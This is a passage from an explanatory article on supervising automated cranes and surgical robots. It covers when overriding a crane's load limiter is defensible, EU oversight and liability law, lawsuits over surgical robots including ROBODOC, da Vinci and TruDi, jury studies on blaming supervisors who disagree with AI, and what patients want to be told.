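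The new standard also moved the key, slowed the crane and required a logger at the same time, so the logger's own effect is unknown. The best evidence that recording can help is slight. Sowman reports that AGD Equipment, a British crane-hire company, monitored overrides remotely. Most happened while drivers were setting up the crane, but a few led the company to question the driver. AGD did not report whether those drivers changed their habits.

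### When an override is defensible

Suppose the display shows a radius of 25 metres although the boom hasn't moved, and the limiter stops the crane. The crew measures the radius with a laser and gets 15 metres. Before the lift, a calibrated load cell weighed the load, hook block and slings at 9.8 tonnes in total. If the chart allows 11.4 tonnes at 15 metres, the crane is at 86% of capacity. The driver can state the reason for an override in one sentence, and both measurements are better than the limiter's data.

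The case of the overweight panel fails this test. The driver would be relying on the drawing, which gives the weight as nine tonnes, but the limiter has measured the actual panel's load and the drawing shows only what the factory meant to make. Experience with similar panels doesn't help either, because the driver can't tell from it how thick this one is. The right response is to take the panel back and weigh it.

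Even when a sensor is faulty, the crew should use the override only for what the fault makes necessary, which here is bringing the panel back to the lorry. At the 2009 meeting, Willim said that after a sensor failure a European crew could use an override only to return the crane to its transport position, while an American crew could carry on working if it knew the exact load and radius. The European rule is safer because the crew's measurement of 15 metres is useless once the boom's angle changes.

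A second person, preferably someone who loses nothing if the lift is late, should repeat the measurement before approving the override. In the United States, OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, also protects the driver from the first kind of pressure by forbidding anyone to require a driver to exceed the crane's capacity. If the girder in Willim's example has just come free, there may be no time to fetch a second person. The 2009 compromise therefore let the driver override the limiter immediately, for one operation. The crane would then not work again until someone reset it with a key held by a site manager or another appointed person. A driver could still have misused that one operation, but would have had to explain it the same day.

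The written record should give the reason, the measurements, the wind and the names of both people. It should also state whether the load went over 100%. FEM recommends a thorough examination after every overload, with magnetic or ultrasonic tests for cracks if necessary. The next driver can't ask for this examination without knowing about the overload.

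## Who answers for an approval or an override

The record of an override shows investigators who approved it, but someone else may have to pay compensation. If a crane driver carelessly overrides a limiter and the load injures someone, the driver's employer usually owes the compensation, because most legal systems make employers liable for their staff's negligence at work. The driver may still lose their job or face prosecution. Whoever planned the lift may also owe compensation, as may the crane's maker if the limiter was defective. In surgery, the possible defendants are the surgeon, the hospital and the company that made the robot.

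### What European law asks of makers and supervisors

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, directly addresses supervision and sets strict duties for AI that it classes as high-risk. AI in a product is generally high-risk if an outside body must assess the product before sale and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. Surgical robots generally need such an assessment.

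Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
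- intervene, or stop the system with a button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The maker must provide the means for all this, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A surgeon doesn't break Article 14 by accepting a bad cut, but national law determines whether the surgeon was negligent.

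The Act sets no standard for how well supervision has to work. A maker could argue that a training course and a warning in the manual about automation bias are enough, even if surgeons still accept most of the wrong proposals they see. A stop button can also satisfy the wording even when it is useless, as it would be for stopping one of STAR's half-second stitches.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law called the Omnibus deferred them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The later date is for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires makers of surgical robots to manage risks and reduce errors in use.

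For cranes, the better guide is the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. During the Omnibus negotiations, lawmakers argued over whether the AI Act should apply directly to machinery at all. The Machinery Regulation's section on supervising autonomous mobile machines requires that the supervisor receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and an alert when a dangerous situation needs attention. From a distance, the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or bring it to a safe position. They may start it only if they can see its movement and working area, directly or through a device such as a camera. The machine must not run when the supervision system is off.

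A docker might step behind a container after the crane has stopped. On a strict reading of the section, an operator who can't see behind the container can't see the working area and may not restart the crane. The port would have to add a camera or send someone to look. The section covers mobile machines, though, so it might apply to a crane that travels along a quay but probably not to a tower crane bolted to its base.

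The regulation also bars control systems with self-evolving behaviour from taking a machine beyond its defined task and movement space. This resembles approving a corridor for the load and letting the crane replan inside it. Software that performs a safety function must also record data on its safety decisions, which must be kept for a year. The record is meant to show regulators that the machine complies, so this rule doesn't entitle an injured worker to a copy.

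### Compensation for a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

That can still be very hard to prove for a program that few people understand. Once a claimant has sued and made a plausible case, the court can therefore order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

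Suppose planning software proposes a cut that is 5 millimetres too deep, the surgeon approves it after a glance, and the patient suffers harm worth €200,000. If the court finds the software defective, its maker owes the patient the full €200,000, even if the surgeon was careless. The maker can then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law, and the surgeon's approval may affect the size of that share.

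### Operator, lift director and appointed person

Crane rules are older and assign duties by role. In the United States, OSHA's construction rules from 2010 cover the operator and the "controlling entity", usually the main contractor. They mention the lift director mainly for lifts that use several cranes. For ordinary lifts, the role comes from an industry standard, ASME B30.5. In Britain, the Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998 require a competent person to plan every lift. British Standard BS 7121 calls this planner the appointed person.

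| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Operator (US) | Stays within rated capacity; may refuse a load over a safety concern until a qualified person has settled it |
| Lift director (US) | Directs the lift on site; stops it if alerted to an unsafe condition; is responsible for any decision to overrule a safety concern |
| Controlling entity (US) | Makes sure the ground is prepared; passes on what it knows about hidden voids, tanks and pipes |
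| Appointed person (UK) | Plans the lift and chooses the crane; has overall control and can stop the work; may delegate tasks but stays responsible |

The American rules divide the job according to what each party is likely to know. For example, a main contractor may have drawings showing an old tank under the site that the crane's operator has no way of detecting. But dividing the job also means a task can be left to no one, as the wind calculation was at Miller Park. The British approach makes this less likely because one person must check that the plan is complete, but it depends heavily on that person's competence and time.

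In Britain, a customer who hires a crane with a driver normally has to provide the appointed person, who plans the lift, whereas the crane company provides one under a contract lift. A builder who hires a crane with a driver but believes it is a contract lift may start work when no one has planned the lift.

These rules assume that people plan the lifts and drive the cranes. Someone watching six automated cranes could reasonably count as the operator of all six, with the right to refuse a restart, but nobody could direct six lifts at once as the American standard requires. A port or builder would have to decide beforehand who approves the software's plan and who answers for overruling a colleague's objection to it.

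### ROBODOC and the risk nobody could name

The most relevant lawsuits involve machines with very different amounts of autonomy. ROBODOC milled bone by itself. German hospitals used it on thousands of patients, many of whom later blamed it for limps and damaged muscles.

In 2006, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on the case of a patient who had suffered a nerve injury during a 1995 operation with the ROBODOC surgical robot. She had sued over her treatment and over what the doctors told her beforehand. The court held that doctors who use a new method must tell the patient that it is new and that unknown risks can't be ruled out. The doctors could have known this in 1995 without understanding the robot's software. The patient still lost, because they had warned her about nerve injury, which was the harm she suffered. The court did not decide whether ROBODOC caused the muscle damage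 that other patients alleged.

Better precision would not have answered the patient's complaint about consent, because a patient can receive a well-fitting implant and still have a legitimate complaint that nobody told her the method was new. *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control* (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison of 78 hip replacements, all planned on ROBODOC's workstation. The implants fitted better on X-rays when the robot milled the bone than when surgeons rasped it by hand, and no thigh bone in the robot group fractured during surgery.

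### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical: warning the hospital

In 2008, a surgeon in Washington State removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci, a surgical robot that does not plan any part of the operation. It was the surgeon's first da Vinci operation without an experienced colleague supervising. The maker, Intuitive Surgical, advised beginners to choose simple cases and avoid obese patients, but Taylor was severely obese. His rectum was torn during the operation, and he suffered lasting complications.

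The surgeon and the hospital settled. The claim against Intuitive went to trial, and the jury found that the company had not been negligent. Intuitive argued that it had warned the surgeon and that the surgeon was the right person to weigh the risks for each patient. In 2017, the Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury should have been told that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. The court did not decide whether Intuitive's warnings were inadequate.

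The hospital needs its own warning because it decides who may use the machine and after how much training. A surgeon who has just finished a course may not be the best judge of whether the course was long enough. The same reasoning seems to apply to a robot that acts by itself. A maker that knows how often its robot signals for help, or how often surgeons miss its errors in tests, could tell the hospital before anyone schedules an operation. But the ruling binds only Washington's courts.

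### The Miller Park verdict

The families of the three ironworkers who died at Miller Park sued the companies responsible for the lift. In December 2000, a jury attributed 97% of the negligence to Mitsubishi, which was in charge of the roof, and 3% to Lampson, which supplied the crane and its supervisor. The jury awarded about $99 million, including $94 million in punitive damages against Mitsubishi.

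Mitsubishi's site manager knew that wind calculations mattered, so the company couldn't easily claim ignorance of the danger. Lampson's supervisor was the crane expert, but the jurors assigned Lampson only 3% of the blame. They evidently gave great weight to who was running the job.

The Wisconsin Court of Appeals threw out the punitive damages in 2003 because it thought the law required an intention to injure, or awareness that injury was practically certain. The state's Supreme Court disagreed in 2005, ruling it enough that Mitsubishi had been aware that its conduct was substantially certain to disregard the workers' rights, including their right to safety. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider whether the award was excessive.

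### TruDi: two strokes and an unanswered question

The most recent dispute is about a machine that only gives information. The TruDi Navigation System shows a surgeon where an instrument is inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. Its distributor Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. The software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

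Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, describes lawsuits by two patients in Texas. Erin Ralph had an operation in June 2022 in which a surgeon inflated a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Donna Fernihough had a similar operation with the same surgeon in May 2023. Both had strokes, and both allege in their suits that a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, was damaged. Ralph sued Acclarent and other defendants in state court, and Fernihough sued Acclarent and several manufacturers in federal court. Both cases were still under way when Reuters published its report.

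| Claim | Made by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TruDi misled the surgeon about where his instruments were | Ralph | Acclarent denies it |
| Acclarent knew or should have known that the AI made the system unreliable | Fernihough | Acclarent denies it |
| Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology | Fernihough | Unproven; the supporting material is sealed |
| The surgeon warned Acclarent of unresolved problems before it added the AI | Fernihough | Reuters couldn't establish whether he did |
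| Acclarent distributed TruDi but did not design or make it | Acclarent | A defence in both suits |

Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says that no credible evidence connects TruDi or its AI with any injury.

What the surgeon could have known is also in dispute. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery" in either operation. The records are sealed, so only the lawyer's description is available. Even if it is accurate, the screen may have shown the instrument in a safe place when it wasn't, or the surgeon may have missed other signs that should have made him doubt the screen. The first would suggest that the makers were responsible and the second that the surgeon was, and both could be true. Both injuries involved the same surgeon and the same system, so comparing them can't establish which explanation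 is right, or whether both are.

Before deciding whom to sue, Ralph asked to question Acclarent under oath to learn whether the fault lay with the surgeon, the doctor who monitored her nerves during the operation, or the navigation device. A trial court granted her request, but an appeals court reversed that order on 7 June, two weeks before her deadline for suing Acclarent (Walker, 2024, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*). The Texas rule required her to show with evidence that the benefit of early questioning outweighed the burden on the company, and she had only asserted it. The court did not decide whether the device was defective or who was at fault.

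Ralph then sued without the company's answers. By January 2025, her lawyers were asking the court to make the surgeon hand over evidence as a "nonparty", according to the title of a filing linked in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026). So he was then a witness in her case, not a defendant. The European directive would not have helped her before she sued either, because its disclosure rule applies only after a claim has begun. It might have helped afterwards, since courts would presume the product defective if its maker withheld evidence.

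The reports sent to the FDA prove little, despite a sharp rise in their number. The agency received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in TruDi's first three years or so, before Acclarent added the AI, and at least 100 in the roughly four years afterwards. The yearly average rose from fewer than three to about 25, and the later reports describe at least ten injured people. But Reuters gives no figures for how often surgeons used the system. If they used it nine times as often in the later period, the rate of reports per operation would hardly have changed. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and it warns that such reports can't establish blame by themselves.

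Courts don't need a new theory to hear a case about a surgical robot that acts by itself. They can ask, as they do now, whether the surgeon took reasonable care, whether the hospital trained its staff, and whether the product was defective. *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026), which mentions a recall of TruDi, calls liability for autonomous systems unresolved, and that is true of how courts would divide the blame between the surgeon and the robot.

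### How jurors might treat a supervisor who disagrees

Few cases of this kind reach a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor accepts or rejects an AI's advice and the patient is harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, they did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

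A radiology experiment measured the cost of disagreeing with an AI. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, told 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In some versions an AI had missed it too, and in others the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. These are the shares of participants who sided with the patient:

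| Missed condition | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them less inclined to blame a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

If surgeons faced the same odds as in the brain-bleed story, one who cared only about avoiding blame would need a strong reason to overrule a robot. The chance of being blamed for a mistake would be 50% after agreeing with the robot and 72.9% after overruling it. Overruling would therefore carry less risk of blame only if the surgeon's own decision were wrong less than about 69% as often as the robot's (0.50 / 0.729). A surgeon who was only slightly more accurate than the robot would face less legal risk by deferring to it, even though overruling it would be safer for the patient.

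This comparison is rough, because missing a bleed on a scan isn't the same as rejecting a proposed cut, and because real jurors hear experts and argue with each other for days. Like real jurors, the participants knew how each story ended, which makes a warning from an AI look more obviously right than it would have at the time.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

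Several supervisors described earlier could end up in that position. A remote operator may hurry a restart because five other cranes are waiting. A surgeon may miss a scan's misalignment because the monitor doesn't show it. In both cases, an investigator could write "the supervisor failed to notice" and be literally correct. That finding would leave the staffing level unchanged and the alignment check still missing.

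But the nearest person does not always take the blame. The Miller Park jury put nearly all of it on the company in charge, and Ralph sued companies in a case to which the surgeon was not a party. Injured people often have good reason to sue a company, since it has more money. Elish's idea is therefore better as a warning about how people explain accidents than as a prediction of who will pay. Even when a court orders a company to pay, the surgeon or operator can still lose their reputation or licence.

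Low catch rates could even protect a supervisor in court. A patient who sues a surgeon for negligence usually has to show that the surgeon took less care than a reasonable colleague, and that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. In the gallbladder experiment, surgeons rejected only about four in ten of the wrong lines. If the same were true in real operations, a surgeon who barely looked could argue that a careful look would probably have missed the error too. Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of avoiding harm, but many don't. The patient could then receive no compensation unless the maker or hospital was also liable.

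### When human control is meaningful

One response is to insist on what philosophers and lawyers call meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2013, the campaign group Article 36 gave the example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. That person is part of the process but has no meaningful control over it.

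Ficuciello and colleagues apply the idea to surgical robots. Approval is meaningful only if the surgeon has enough time and information to make a judgement and act on it. What this requires depends on the machine:

- If a robot resists or corrects the surgeon's hand, the surgeon must be able to override it. A boundary that the robot has learned from data needs more frequent checks than one the surgeon drew.
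- If a robot carries out a task by itself, the surgeon must watch and be ready to intervene. Soft tissue demands closer attention than bone.
- If a robot proposes its own plan, the surgeon must understand the reasons for it, be able to compare it with alternatives, and have time to choose.

The last requirement is hard to meet because a surgeon who sees only a proposed incision can't compare it with an alternative unless they think of one. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that robots may need to explain their plans, but explanations did little to help doctors reject wrong advice in the experiments described earlier.

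They also use the idea to decide when a surgeon should answer for harm a robot has done. A surgeon who neglected a duty of control might be responsible if carrying it out properly might have averted the harm. A surgeon who can show that they carried out their duties can rebut the accusation, and attention may then turn to others, such as the engineers.

Suppose a robot cuts 2 millimetres too deep because of a bad registration. If the hospital required a probe check at six points and the surgeon skipped it, both conditions probably hold. If the surgeon did the check and every reading was good, the surgeon did what the hospital asked, and investigators should look at the tracking system and at whether six points were enough. If the hospital never provided a probe, the surgeon can hardly have neglected a duty to use one. The test works much better when someone has written the duties down before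 the operation than when a court has to work them out afterwards.

Ficuciello and colleagues point out a difficulty with automating the stitching of tiny blood vessels. One reason to automate it is that few surgeons can do it by hand, so a robot could let less experienced surgeons offer the operation. But perhaps only the experts can tell when the robot is going wrong. If so, either they have to supervise, which removes much of the benefit, or someone has to find out whether people can learn to supervise an operation they can't perform.

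Human approval can also take time the patient doesn't have. If an aneurysm bursts, a robot might one day be able to control the bleeding faster than a surgeon could approve its plan. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that such a robot might act without approval, but only on a narrow task of this kind. No robot had this ability when they wrote. If a robot did act alone, the surgeon would have no decision to answer for during the emergency, and responsibility would move to whoever had judged the robot fit to do so.

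### The case for naming someone

Patients and workers are usually worse off when nobody is responsible, so there is a case for naming one supervisor, even though Elish's warning might suggest that this is unfair. A person who has to sign for a lift has a reason to ask for the missing wind calculation, and a rigger with a doubt knows whom to tell. After an accident, the injured know whom to approach first. If a software company, a crane company, a port and three subcontractors share responsibility, each can plausibly say that it relied on the others.

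This reply is strong but incomplete, because a named person may still feel unable to object, as Lampson's supervisor at Miller Park did. The American standard on lift directors is more helpful because it also covers disagreement. The operator can refuse the load, and a lift director who overrules a concern becomes responsible for doing so. That makes it harder for a manager to apply pressure and leave the consequences to someone else.

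It is probably fairest to name a person for each check and make them answer for it only if they had the time, information and authority to carry it out. A surgeon can answer for identifying the duct before a robot cuts it. The robot's maker can better answer for a tracking error that no test in the operating theatre could reveal, and a port for giving one operator too many cranes. A fault can still surprise everyone and leave no one answerable, but compensation that doesn't require proof of carelessness can cover some of those cases.

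### What patients expect, and what they should hear

In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee interviewed 50 recent surgery patients about robots that perform some actions without the surgeon's control. All 50 expected the surgeon to be physically present throughout (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026, *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*). They also expected the surgeon to oversee the robot's decisions, adapt to changes and take over if something went wrong.

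Most (56%) were quite or extremely willing to have such an operation. Willingness depended on what the robot would control. The share willing to let it control the instruments was 46% according to the paper's abstract, or 43% according to its results section, but only 14% were willing to let it control decisions that could leave the patient disabled. Nearly everyone wanted the surgeon to keep a high level of control over every part of the operation.

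Some patients also worried that surgeons would come to rely on the robot and lose the skill to finish an operation without it. The fear is reasonable, because a surgeon who only watches gets less practice and may be less able to step in when a patient needs it.

The sample was small, and the researchers had contacted 572 people to get it, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviewers also began by describing several benefits of the robots, which may have raised willingness. The answers are more useful as a guide to what patients want to know. Wu and colleagues gave them a list of topics and asked which they would need to hear about before deciding. These are some of the results:

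| Topic | Patients who wanted it |
|---|---|
| How the team will use the robot | 98% |
| The risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| The team's experience with robot-assisted surgery | 86% |
| Evidence that such robots work | 78% |
| How much autonomy the robot will have | 74% |
| How the surgeon will deal with a system failure | 74% |
| How often this robot has done the operation | 70% |
| The limits of what the robot can do | 60% |
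| Payments by the surgeon or hospital to the robot's maker | 22% |

Patients compared the robot with a trainee. They expect to be told if a junior doctor will do part of the operation, and how experienced that doctor is. They also didn't want to be among the first people a robot had operated on. If the method was new, the German court would require doctors to tell patients that they were among the first.

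A device's maker can also pay the surgeon who uses it. Reuters found in a federal database that the surgeon in the two TruDi cases had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent up to 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. Such payments are common and don't show that a surgeon's advice was wrong, but a patient who relies on the surgeon to doubt the machine when necessary might still want to know about them.

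Ehsan Jazini, a spine surgeon whom Congdon interviewed, says he shows patients examples of robotic surgery and discusses its benefits, its risks and why he would use it. Ficuciello and colleagues would also tell patients about the surgeon's powers to override the robot. They argue that this matters most when a robot is new and nobody has reliable figures on how often it fails. If the surgeon can't answer a patient's technical questions, an engineer could join the conversation.

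An honest description of those powers has to be specific. "Your surgeon can stop the robot at any time" would be true of a robot that sews like STAR, but a patient might take it to mean that the surgeon can prevent a bad stitch. It would be more accurate to say that the surgeon approves each stitch before the needle moves, can't stop the needle once it fires, and can repair a bad stitch if they notice it.
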